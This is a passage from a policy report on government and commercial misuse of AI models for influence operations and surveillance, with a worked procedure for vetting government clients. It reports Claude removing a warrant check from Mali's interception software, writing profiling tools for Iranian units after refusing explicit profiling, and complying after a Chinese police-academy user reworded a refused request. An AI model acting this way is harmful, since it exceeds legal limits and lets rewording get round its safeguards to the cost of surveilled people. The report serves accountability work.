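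Anthropic traced the more elaborate Malaysian operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to a "political operations ecosystem". The company used Claude to build a system that combined census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to target people by race, religion and attitudes to royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and it fabricated dossiers against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. A platform user asked for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. Anthropic rated the operation category 2 and found no evidence that it had reached genuine communities.

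The reports do not show that the prime minister or his party ordered those views. A rich supporter may pay for a campaign that helps an incumbent, or a firm may run one to win business, without the incumbent's knowledge. The Istanbul company was also pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. A provider that had looked only for requests from the government would have missed this company.

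### Campaigns for hire

A firm that sells political influence can have several clients with opposing aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries outside the United States. The operator gave every account a personality and a political alignment. Claude wrote replies in the right language and decided, based on the client's aims, whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic considered the messages consistent with a state-affiliated campaign but could not confirm that any state was behind them.

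The operation also exposed a weakness in the Breakout Scale. None of its content went viral, and the operator did not intend it to. The accounts instead promoted moderate political views over a long period and engaged with tens of thousands of genuine users. A person who has exchanged friendly messages with a fake neighbour for months may be more open to persuasion than someone who has scrolled past a popular post, but the scale gives this kind of influence a low rating. Anthropic called for new measures to supplement the scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up that suggestion with a framework that also considers how far fake accounts have joined a community and how individual people interact with an AI. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has shown that this service changed its targets' opinions, so the size of the harm is unknown.

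In a second commercial case, from its September 2026 report, Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic noticed the network when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the 318 articles about Congo supported its government. Anthropic suspected that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that a government had directed the operation. The operation stayed in category 2.

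### Foreign states and the channels they control

Incumbents can also benefit from campaigns that another state runs. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui that Russia's Wagner Group set up in 2017. The content favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored journalists' articles by political criteria and recommended whom to dismiss. The operator also forged documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie. Anthropic described the work as state-directed and rated it category 4, because the station broadcast the content every day and other local outlets carried it. Claude refused when the operator asked it to name real people as militants so that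 the security forces would act against them, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

This operation used much the same kind of text as the ones in Ghana and the Philippines but had a radio station to broadcast it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and different X accounts posted six of them. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers received 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of the audience mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets are a small sample, and an account may be popular partly because its owner chooses better tweets, but Anthropic noticed the same pattern across its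 cases. The operations with the widest genuine reach were those that distributed their content through state media.

Unlike the Kenyan marketer, a ministry usually has a press office, official accounts and, in many countries, a public broadcaster. The low ratings of most pro-government campaigns are therefore weak evidence about what a government could do with the same model under a contract. An official who openly broadcast misleading material on national radio might not even be running an influence operation in the usual sense, because everyone would know who was speaking.

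Other foreign operations targeted elections or international opinion. Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used Claude to help spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. OpenAI banned an account, probably Russian, that criticised the West in articles for African news sites, written under the name of a scholar who does not seem to exist. Several sites published them, so the operation reached the low end of category 4. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts promoting a supposed expert institute based in Israel.

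In its report, Anthropic also linked a Claude account, with high confidence, to government officials of the United Arab Emirates, the first partner in OpenAI for Countries. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a Swiss organisation and wrote testimony on Sudan that did not mention the Emirates, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The user also compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan. Nothing connects this to OpenAI's agreement, but any provider negotiating with a government can read what a competitor has published about it.

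### Surveillance in Mali, Iran and China

No Breakout rating applies to surveillance, which can be most harmful when it stays secret. In Mali, one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, designed and wrote software for Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform covers all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards, about as many as Mali has people. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise speakers by voice after they change SIM cards, flag users of encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. An officer can also enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model.

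Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) lists the case under "Spyware in Mali". Spyware usually means software planted on a target's phone, but Lakana 360 draws on the mobile networks, so a journalist who replaced their phone every week could still be within its reach.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the software that writes dossiers. The system was to keep the data indefinitely. Anthropic banned the account, so the consultant could no longer use Claude for design work. The ban did not affect the platform, because the intelligence service runs it on local machines with other models.

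Soldiers have ruled Mali since coups in 2020 and 2021, the first of which overthrew a president re-elected in 2018. Anthropic cited the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil-society groups. Mali therefore shows what a surveillance system can become when voters and courts can no longer restrain its users. The consultant's work came years after the coups, so these soldiers did not inherit the system from a democracy, but others could. If an elected government had built Lakana 360 with the warrant check, the soldiers who replaced it would have needed only an engineer willing to remove the check, and the provider could not have disabled the system.

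The case also supports the argument that AI removes a practical obstacle to mass surveillance. Building a national interception system used to require a team of engineers, any of whom might object, resign or talk to a reporter. In this case one consultant directed the work, and Anthropic called Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce". The state still had to obtain access to the mobile networks, which no model could supply.

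Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also used Claude to build an interface for Arman, a shared system in which each person's file lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and has a tab marked "action". The other unit, based in Qom, built tools to identify the people behind phone numbers and messaging accounts. It also built a browser extension that posed as a guide to prayer times while collecting users' identities. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but complied with many requests to write software for doing so.

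The Chinese cases in Anthropic's reports involve more routine office work. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Someone at a police academy used it to assign ten private citizens to categories of "control", including close monitoring and coercive summonses. Claude refused this user's initial request but gave the guidance after the user reworded it. A local state security bureau prepared daily briefings on overseas dissidents, asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and wrote a manual so colleagues could do the same. Other users compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners, noting anything they could use as leverage. One tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters, using Claude to write in an Arabic dialect the user did not speak.

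A year earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) had described more tentative use. One user, probably connected to a government body, asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. The user did not ask the model to build the system. OpenAI thought the activity it had seen was consistent with individuals trying out ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. The manual and automated reports Anthropic found suggest that some Chinese offices had gone further by 2026, but the two companies looked at different users, so the comparison can't establish a trend.

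These cases are relevant to fragile democracies because the tasks are easy to transfer, although China and Iran are not fragile democracies themselves and their security services would probably have found other tools. Summarising the news, maintaining a database and drafting a daily briefing are among the first things any interior ministry would want from a model, and a provider may struggle to tell from the requests alone whether a briefing is about road accidents or activists.

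### Who benefited and who held the account

The table sorts the main cases by who stood to benefit and by the user's relationship with the provider. "Ordinary account" includes the accounts of developers and private firms. Those who stood to benefit did not necessarily order or pay for the activity.

| Beneficiary | Ordinary account | Government client with a contract |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own incumbent | Influence: Rwanda, Ghana, Philippines, Kenya, Malaysia. Surveillance: Mali, Iran, China | No published case |
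| A foreign state | Russian campaigns in Moldova and across Africa; Emirati campaign on Sudan; Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister | No published case |
| Both | Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | No published case |
| Unclear, or a group out of power | Anthropic's 2025 influence service; LKM's news sites; fake news for Bangladesh's Awami League | No published case |

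In the Bangladeshi case, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. Parties outside government use the same methods, but they do not also control the police. The campaign against Japan's prime minister is the clearest example of an operation that continued without the provider's model, and it shows some of the limits of the evidence.

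The right-hand column is empty. Perhaps government clients behave better because they have signed a contract and the provider knows who they are. Security agencies in China and Iran could not appear there because Anthropic does not offer them its service. But providers also see the least under some government contracts. Anthropic could not see what the US Department of War asked Claude to do, so it could not have written a threat report about it. A provider that caught a client ministry profiling reporters might prefer to settle the matter privately. Good conduct, undetected abuse and unpublished abuse would all leave the column empty, so a provider should not cite it as evidence that its government clients are safe.

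The boundary between the columns is not firm either, because a state can be the customer of a provider's customer. A consultant to Mali's intelligence service had a Claude subscription. Another vendor in Anthropic's report, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, was using Claude to build a platform that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political loyalty, probably for state customers in the Gulf.

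### Limits of the evidence

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic stated that its examples were the most notable and novel misuse it found, rather than typical cases, and OpenAI called its account of Chinese surveillance a "limited snapshot". The reports therefore cannot show how often incumbents misuse AI, or whether Kenya has more of a problem than Senegal, since a country may be missing only because no investigator has looked there. Both companies also have an interest in how the reports make them look. A long list of disrupted operations suggests vigilance, and low Breakout ratings suggest that the operations did little harm before the company acted.

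Providers rely heavily on outsiders to find these operations. The Rwandan investigation began with Clemson, the one in the Central African Republic with the research group All Eyes on Wagner, and the one into Russian articles in African media with Meta. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the activity in Kenya after seeing banned users return to its own service. This help depends on researchers, journalists and rival companies paying attention, so it offers less protection in a country whose independent press has closed, or where the campaign uses a language that few investigators read.

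A company also sees only the use of its own models, and an operation can switch to others. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Some weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which suggested to OpenAI that the work had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also described running Chinese models on local machines. If the user had not come back, OpenAI might have counted the refusal as a success.

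Two other operations seem to have resumed with a different model. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes about 150 accounts that often praised Azerbaijan's government and may have belonged to a commercial operation. They stopped posting after OpenAI banned their operators in June 2024. Some resumed in August, and a few of their posts then looked AI-generated, but not by OpenAI's models. In Rwanda, according to the journalism network Forbidden Stories, an account that Clemson had identified later posted images attacking the South African president that were made with Grok, the model built into X. The A2Z accounts' months of silence suggest that bans are still useful, particularly when an election falls during such a gap.

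Providers have limited visibility after content leaves their services. Once an operation goes live, Anthropic must depend on public posts and on what other companies share. In the Rwandan case, OpenAI confirmed thousands of tweets, while the Clemson group counted more than 650,000 messages from the whole network. The figures don't conflict, because they measure different things, but OpenAI's figure alone would give a poor idea of the network's size.

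The reports establish what happened more often than who paid for it. They name DigitSol, Comm&Sense and LKM but not their clients. Where the evidence points to a state, the companies' confidence varies. Anthropic was highly confident about the Emirati and Iranian cases, had medium confidence that a contractor ran one Chinese briefing service for government clients, and had low confidence that the user seeking informants in Syria was a contractor rather than a state security officer. A provider that uses these cases to judge a government should keep these qualifications, because "linked to a firm that praised the president" is a much weaker finding than "working for the intelligence service".

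Some of the most striking numbers come from the people under investigation. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians, but this is a claim about its own productivity, and officials have reasons to exaggerate to their superiors. The Malaysian platform's own dashboard counted millions of views and likes, which Anthropic could not check. Anthropic's descriptions are also sometimes inconsistent. Its overview of influence operations lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the Emirati case study, Anthropic says it could not confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience.

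Independent evidence strengthens a few of the cases. Clemson researchers studied the Rwandan network before OpenAI did, and in 2023 Forbidden Stories used a leaked brochure to describe an S2T product whose functions closely match what Anthropic later observed. Anthropic's findings about Lakana 360 are more consequential but rest mainly on one consultant's conversations with Claude. Those conversations are strong evidence of what the consultant built, but much weaker evidence of whom the intelligence service has since used it against.

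## Vetting a government client before signing

Most of the misuse in the threat reports came through ordinary accounts, and the provider identified the user only after something had gone wrong. A government that wants a contract, however, has to identify itself and explain what it wants. The provider can then find out who will use the model, and for what, while it would still lose only the sale by refusing. Makers of surveillance equipment faced this problem first, and the US government wrote them a checklist that still suits AI companies well.

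### The State Department's checklist

The US State Department (2020) addressed its guidance to American companies whose products a foreign government could use for surveillance, whether or not the seller intended that. The guidance is voluntary and, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills noted, imposes no obligations under US law. According to Ropes & Gray's *U.S. State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance* (2020), a summary by another law firm, it covers data analytics as well as sensors and biometric identification, so a language model that can sort people's messages falls within it. A seller should:

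1. work out how a customer could misuse the product;
2. examine the human rights record of the agency that will use it;
3. review the country's laws on surveillance, privacy and expression;
4. check the resellers and anyone else involved in the sale;
5. adapt the product to make misuse harder;
6. write safeguards into the contract and give people a way to report abuse;
7. keep checking after the sale;
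8. report publicly on all this at least once a year.

For the first four steps, the guidance lists red flags such as a law that gives the government access to company data without proper oversight, or signs that the stated customer is not the only one. One red flag does not have to end a deal. The seller considers it alongside the others and the circumstances, including how easily the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere.

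The department does not seem to have withdrawn the guidance, but it has removed much of the support for it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Business and human rights in the United States* describes a restructuring that eliminated the department's business and human rights team, including the staff who worked on technology and due diligence. The guidance also refers sellers to the department's annual country human rights reports, which now cover fewer issues. Spokesperson Tammy Bruce said the department had rewritten the reports to be easier to read and focus more on President Trump's priorities (WHRO, 2025). By September 2025, the US State Department's newer *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) was on an archive of the previous administration's website. A provider can still follow the 2020 checklist, but it should look elsewhere for much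 of its evidence.

*Comments US State Department Draft Guidance Export Surveillance Technology* (2019), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, objected to the checklist because "surveillance" describes how a customer uses a product rather than the product itself. It added that many companies can't judge whether a foreign agency is likely to abuse what they sell, and asked the department to give them more help. The first objection is even stronger for language models, which have no single purpose. Lack of expertise is a weaker excuse for OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford to hire country specialists, than for a small reseller.

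The European Union has a newer checklist, backed by law. Under the Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), exporters must notify the authorities if they know a customer intends to use a cyber-surveillance product for internal repression or serious human rights violations. But the rule applies only to products designed mainly for covert surveillance. A general-purpose model does not meet that definition, although a complete monitoring system that contains one might. European export law would therefore rarely stop the sale of a chatbot to an interior ministry. The American guidance covers that sale but is voluntary.

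### How providers choose government clients

OpenAI's July 2026 principles are the fullest published account of how a provider chooses government partners, although they apply only to national security and law enforcement. OpenAI prioritises governments that share its values, meaning those committed to using its technology lawfully, accountably and for the benefit of their people. It treats the United States as a special case because it is the company's home country. It also expects to work with US allies and partners whose access to AI would help keep the global balance favourable to democracy.

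OpenAI concedes that some important US partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It names none, though the United Arab Emirates is an obvious candidate. In such cases, strategic alignment with the United States may count but should not decide the question. OpenAI will also consider how democratic the government is, how well it protects rights, how strong its oversight and laws are, and how risky the proposed deployment would be. Even if a government is eligible, OpenAI can refuse any particular use, and it may narrow, suspend or end the partnership if the government's conduct keeps conflicting with the principles.

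OpenAI's 2026 principles are a real advance on the approach to security it set out for OpenAI for Countries in 2025. The 2025 document covered American technological leadership, a coalition for "democratic AI" and the protection of the company's models, but it contained no test of a partner's human rights record. However, OpenAI has still published no list of eligible countries and no scores or weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a close US ally with captured courts would pass. The absence of a public list is understandable, because one would cause diplomatic offence and soon go out of date.

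The secrecy about past decisions is harder to justify. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up a body of "case law" but promises to share those precedents only "with the company". Courts publish their judgments so that the next person in a similar position can rely on them. A journalist in a fragile democracy can't hold OpenAI to a precedent that only its employees can read. A summary without the client's name or operational details would give outsiders most of what they need.

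The early cases have also been easy. When OpenAI announced the principles, it listed the partners that already had special access to its cyber defence tools: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions. It is unclear how OpenAI would handle an interior ministry in a country whose democracy is weakening.

Anthropic has published criteria for a narrower decision, which is whether to give a government agency looser terms. Its *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what Anthropic considers: whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards exist, and how far independent and democratic bodies oversee the agency. These are good questions, but a ministry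 that accepts the standard terms does not have to answer them. The page's only example is foreign intelligence analysis, so a reader would not have guessed that the Department of War could also use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic also refuses customers in certain regions, including China. Since 2025 it has also refused any company, wherever it operates, in which owners from those regions directly or indirectly hold more than 50%. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Chinese companies had been getting around the earlier rule by using subsidiaries abroad.

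Google has published much less. Its AI Principles, as quoted on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas (*Google AI Principles*, 2026), promise due diligence to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" but include no criteria for government clients. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the quoted wording almost meaningless compared with the firmer commitment it replaced.

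Microsoft, which sells AI through its Azure cloud service, is changing its vetting after a failure. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its relationship with the Israeli defence ministry as a standard commercial one, with the same terms of use as for any customer. In August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, a form of mass surveillance that Microsoft prohibits. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, an outside law firm found evidence for parts of The Guardian's account, and Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services in September 2025.

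The investigators looked only at Microsoft's own business records because the company does not read its customers' content. A provider with the same policy can't rely on discovering a breach later, so it has to ask more questions before signing. Microsoft now intends to strengthen its pre-contract review of national security work, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) also reported in June, but the company has not published the criteria.

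### Judging the country or judging the use

A provider can accept or refuse whole countries, or it can judge each proposed use. A country-level rule is simple, outsiders can check whether the provider applies it, and a sales team can't argue its way around it deal by deal. It also accounts for uses the provider will never see, such as police reading another ministry's files.

A country rule makes most sense when a product serves everyone in a country. In 2021 Google planned a cloud region, a group of data centres, in Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2021) called on Google to halt the plan and raised questions about what data it would store there and how much access the Saudi government could have. Vetting each Google customer would not have answered those questions, because the risk came from where the data would be stored. The same applies to the data centres that OpenAI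 offers to partner countries.

A rule that grants or denies access to a model by country is too crude. It treats a vaccination programme and a police database alike, and a small change in a country's rating can reverse the decision. Judging each use avoids both problems. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft approved some Israeli government requests for emergency help in rescuing hostages and refused others. It gave this help outside its standard contract. The services it later disabled were ones Israel's defence ministry had used under the standard terms.

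A provider that vets a government client by its proposed use has to be able to tell whether the client keeps to that use. If the provider runs the model on its own servers and can examine the requests, it can base its decision mostly on the proposed use. If the model runs on a classified network, or a contractor holds the logs, the provider has to trust the client to do what it said. The best evidence of whether it will is what the agency has done before and whether anyone in the country has been able to stop it. The country's democracy rating is most useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for. A health ministry in Norway may need only a few checks, but one in a country where democracy is declining should have to answer more questions, even about a harmless use.

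The procedure below has eight steps. An invented country called Orvania shows how they work. Its score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy has fallen from 0.66 to 0.54 in three years, and its next election is 14 months away. The government has sent a provider two requests through the same local software firm. One is for an assistant to help nurses in 240 public clinics look up treatment guidelines and write visit notes. The other is for a system to analyse social media posts for the interior ministry and detect "threats to public order".

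### 1. Identify the real end user

The provider needs a written statement of which bodies will use the model, who will receive its output, who is paying and where the data will be kept. It should compare the statement with the budget line, the tender documents and the contractor's ownership records. A contractor may not name the agency it is buying for, either deliberately or because it considers itself the customer. Anthropic's ownership rule would not help, since a locally owned firm that works for the police would pass. The State Department guidance recommends that sellers require resellers to do their own due diligence. This is useful, but the provider would still depend on someone who earns money from the sale. If the contractor refuses to name the agency, the provider should not sign.

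In Orvania, the contractor names a National Communications Agency as the user of the social media system, but the interior ministry is funding it, and the prime minister's press office would be among those receiving its daily report. The system would therefore serve the incumbent as well as the police. The clinic request appears to be what it claims to be, except that the nurses' notes would go to a government data centre that the interior ministry runs.

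### 2. Rate the country

A provider should check how a country's democracy ratings have changed as well as their current level, and should use ratings from more than one organisation. Orvania's rating fell by 0.12, enough to meet V-Dem's test for a country becoming less democratic, although V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy.

Ratings lag behind a crackdown, so the provider also needs a dated list of recent events, such as changes to the courts, arrests of journalists, new surveillance laws or a postponed vote. Someone who reads the local language should compile it. The list for Orvania includes a law passed four months ago that makes it an offence to publish "false statements about officials". The latest scores do not yet reflect that law. The provider does not treat the country's decline as a reason to refuse either request, but it asks for more evidence on both and passes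 the decision to more senior staff.

### 3. Rate the agency

The State Department guidance recommends studying the particular agency, including whether it has targeted journalists or minorities and how close it is to the security services. Evidence includes court judgments, audit reports, news stories, the findings of human rights groups and information about how the agency has used similar tools. A lack of complaints can be misleading, because people may have been afraid to complain or had nowhere to do so. An agency's record may also be a poor guide if the government has just replaced its leadership.

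Orvania's interior ministry has a bad record. Over the past year, its police have summoned people for questioning about posts that criticised the government. The health ministry's auditors have found overspending but no misuse of patient data. But a local newspaper has reported that police obtained clinic records to identify people injured at a protest. The health ministry did not hand them over willingly.

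### 4. Rate the use

For each use, the provider should find out whose data the model will process, whether it will name individuals, and what officials will do with the result, then judge how severe the worst realistic outcome would be. A description of the purpose is weak evidence on its own, and a sample of the output is much better because it shows what officials expect to receive. The provider should also ask whether the client could use the product for something worse without modifying it, a factor in the State Department guidance.

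A government can buy a system for a neutral use and later extend it to others. A system that counts posts about a flood needs few changes to count posts about a minister, and then to list who wrote them. In Mali, Claude removed a warrant check because one consultant asked it to. The provider should therefore write down what would count as a new use, such as adding names, a new source of data or another agency, and treat any of these as a new request.

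The sample report for Orvania's interior ministry lists the 50 most influential critics of the new law on false statements, with links to their accounts. Nothing in it concerns violence. The people listed could face arrest, and the provider could not undo the harm. In the clinics, the main dangers are a wrong dose in a nurse's notes and a leak of patient records. A wrong dose can kill, so the provider would have to test the assistant in Orvania's languages and on its treatment guidelines, and a nurse would have to check every note.

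### 5. Find an oversight body that could see the system

Almost every country has a court, auditor or data protection commissioner with some authority over a ministry. The provider needs to know whether that body can inspect this system, has staff who understand it and can order the ministry to stop using it. The best evidence is when the body last ruled against the government and whether the government obeyed. Some oversight bodies have little power in practice, so a provider that counts every body named in the law will approve almost any government client.

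In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for democratic oversight bodies over the following year. It also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine what officials asked a model, what the model answered and which other software it used. The oversight body, rather than OpenAI, would control the evidence. This could help an auditor who lacks technical staff, but it would not protect a commissioner whom the prime minister can dismiss.

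Last year Orvania's data protection commissioner fined a public hospital for handling records carelessly, and the hospital paid. She could also inspect the clinic assistant. But the interior ministry has exempted its public order work from her authority, and the parliamentary committee that should supervise it has not met for a year, so nobody independent of the government could see the social media system.

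### 6. Consult local civil society

Local people often know things that don't appear in ratings or documents. For a health project, the provider might talk to nurses, patients' groups and rural doctors. For anything involving police, it should talk to journalists, lawyers, election observers and members of the minorities most likely to be affected. It should ask what the agency has done to people like them and what they expect it to do with this tool.

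Google's Saudi plan shows how little outsiders may learn about a consultation. Scoop's *Saudi's Human Rights Track Record Says It All* reports that Google told campaigners it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment, but not what steps it had taken in response or whether anyone had consulted the people who might be affected. Consultation can also fail if the government recommends the groups, if a confidentiality agreement stops the provider from describing the product, or if the talks happen after executives have decided. Because it can put participants at risk, the provider should let them choose how to communicate and should not tell the client who they were.

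The nurses' union in Orvania wants the assistant because rural clinics have no doctors on most days, but it warns that patients will stay away if they think police can read their notes. The journalists' union sends copies of 11 police summonses, each citing a social media post. Neither union can speak for everyone, and the journalists have an obvious interest, but the provider can check the summonses.

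### 7. Decide, and record why

Someone who does not depend on the sale and has the authority to refuse it should decide whether to sign. *Google and Amazon* (2026), from the American digital rights group EFF, cites reporting that Google's own lawyers and policy staff had warned that its cloud services could be linked to human rights abuses, and accuses the company of looking the other way. If this account is right, Google's staff identified the risk but the company failed to act on their warning.

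The provider refuses the interior ministry's request because the system identifies critics by name and no independent body could see how officials use it. There are other red flags, but these two would be enough. If Orvania's civil protection agency wanted a tool that counted reports of flooded roads without recording who posted them, the provider could consider that as a new request.

The provider approves the clinic assistant on condition that the notes stay on servers outside the interior ministry's control, that police need a court order to see them, and that the commissioner can inspect the system. If the government won't accept those conditions, the provider could still offer a version that answers questions about treatment guidelines and stores no patient notes. Nurses would lose some of the benefit, but the police would have no new records to take.

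If the government insists on both systems or neither, the provider should still refuse. This is the most painful outcome in the example, since rural patients would go without the health project because of a decision about the police. Accepting would show every government that it can get a surveillance system by tying it to a health project. The interior ministry may still build its system with an open model, but without the provider's help.

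Whatever the decision, the provider should write down the evidence and the reasons, and publish a summary if it can do so safely. Orvania's journalists could then point out a mistake, and the next government to ask for a similar system would know what to expect.

### 8. Set a date for review

A review needs a date and a list of events that would bring it forward. Under the State Department guidance, a seller should repeat its checks before renewing a licence or providing a new service, and when the business relationship changes substantially or social or political changes could lead to misuse. Since its investigation, Microsoft has adopted a similar idea and is re-examining what should trigger extra checks. Reviews tend to fail unnoticed, when the contract renews automatically or the account manager who negotiated it fills in last year's form again.

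For Orvania's clinics, the provider schedules reviews after six months and after 11 months, three months before the election. By the second review, the pressure to use public services for the campaign will be growing, but there will still be time to change the contract before polling day. The provider would also review the contract immediately if the commissioner lost her powers, if police demanded patient notes without a court order, or if the government moved the records back to the interior ministry's data centre. Such a move might look like routine maintenance, so the provider should require the health ministry to give notice before moving the records anywhere.

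## Writing limits and oversight into the contract

The conditions for Orvania's clinic assistant protect patients only if a contract makes them binding and someone can enforce them. That contract starts from the provider's published usage policy, which already prohibits many of the worst uses. The contract can add limits for a risky client or include a usage exception, which relaxes the policy for one customer, usually a government.

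### What the published rules prohibit

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that ConductAtlas lists as effective from 12 November 2026 is stricter about police work than its competitors' rules. Customers may not use Claude to make or even suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute. They may not track people without consent through their location, biometrics, online activity or associations, or build tools that do so. They also may not use Claude to identify content for a government to censor. Police and courts can still use it for legal research.

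A government can negotiate exceptions to some of these rules, and Anthropic's policy has allowed this since at least June 2024. But according to Anthropic's help page on exceptions as of December 2025, the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, weapons and disinformation campaigns still applied to agencies allowed to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic also limited exceptions to models at its AI Safety Level 2, which excludes the models it considers more dangerous.

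Under its July 2026 principles for security and law enforcement clients, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement, or uses that evade the law, elections or oversight. "Domestic" refers to the country of whichever government is using the model, so the rule protects Kenyans from Kenya's government. By contrast, the ban on domestic surveillance in OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War covers only "U.S. persons and nationals". The ban on evading elections and oversight is especially useful in a fragile democracy because it protects the institutions that restrain an incumbent, but it may not help if the incumbent abolishes an audit by law.

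The two companies differ most on whether a model may advise officials. OpenAI prohibits systems that make or automatically trigger decisions about matters such as arrest, detention and essential services, but it lets a model advise an officer who then decides. Anthropic's standard policy prohibits the advice too. OpenAI acknowledges that officials may defer to a model or lack the time to check it, and an officer who has to approve 50 names in an hour has little time to judge each one. For medical treatment and public benefits, Anthropic's rule is closer to OpenAI's. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation and be able to change it, and the patient or claimant must know that AI was involved. A ministry can skip the review when it grants a benefit but not when it refuses one.

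The Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct covers customers who build on its AI services, including OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft's 2026 product terms also apply the code to some models from other providers. The code prohibits "unlawful" tracking and, separately, any ongoing surveillance of individuals without their consent. It also bans inferring sensitive attributes such as religion, with an unusual exception. Police, courts and government officials may do this lawfully if they are subject to judicial oversight in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary". Making the exception depend on the quality of a country's courts is a good model for contracts in fragile democracies. But the code does not specify who decides whether a judiciary is fair and independent, so in practice the decision falls to Microsoft.

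Google's AI Principles contain nothing as specific, and the clearest guide to its position is an unpublished contract. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* relays reporting by The Information on Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon. Under the agreement, the AI system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. "Should not" is weaker than "must not", and Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings at the government's request, so the government can ask it to remove the filter that would have enforced these limits.

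### When one word decides the case

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament took one day to pass a law banning Pride marches. According to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, the law also let police use facial recognition for any infraction, even jaywalking, when before they could use it only for offences that carried a prison sentence. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Bans LGBT Pride Events* (2025) adds that police could use it to identify a march's organisers and attendees, both of whom faced fines.

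Suppose the police had asked a provider for a system to match faces in footage of a march. A rule against "unlawful" tracking would not have stopped them, because parliament had just made it lawful. OpenAI's principles prohibit "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, but the police could have argued that the new law both authorised and constrained theirs. OpenAI could still have refused because it opposes inferring sensitive traits in order to disadvantage people. It also opposes retaliating against people for exercising their rights, but only when they do so lawfully, and the march was illegal. Anthropic's rule, like Microsoft's on ongoing surveillance, depends on the consent of the person under surveillance, which no parliament can give for them. A contract in a fragile democracy should therefore define prohibited uses by what officials do to people, and use international human rights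 law where it needs a legal standard.

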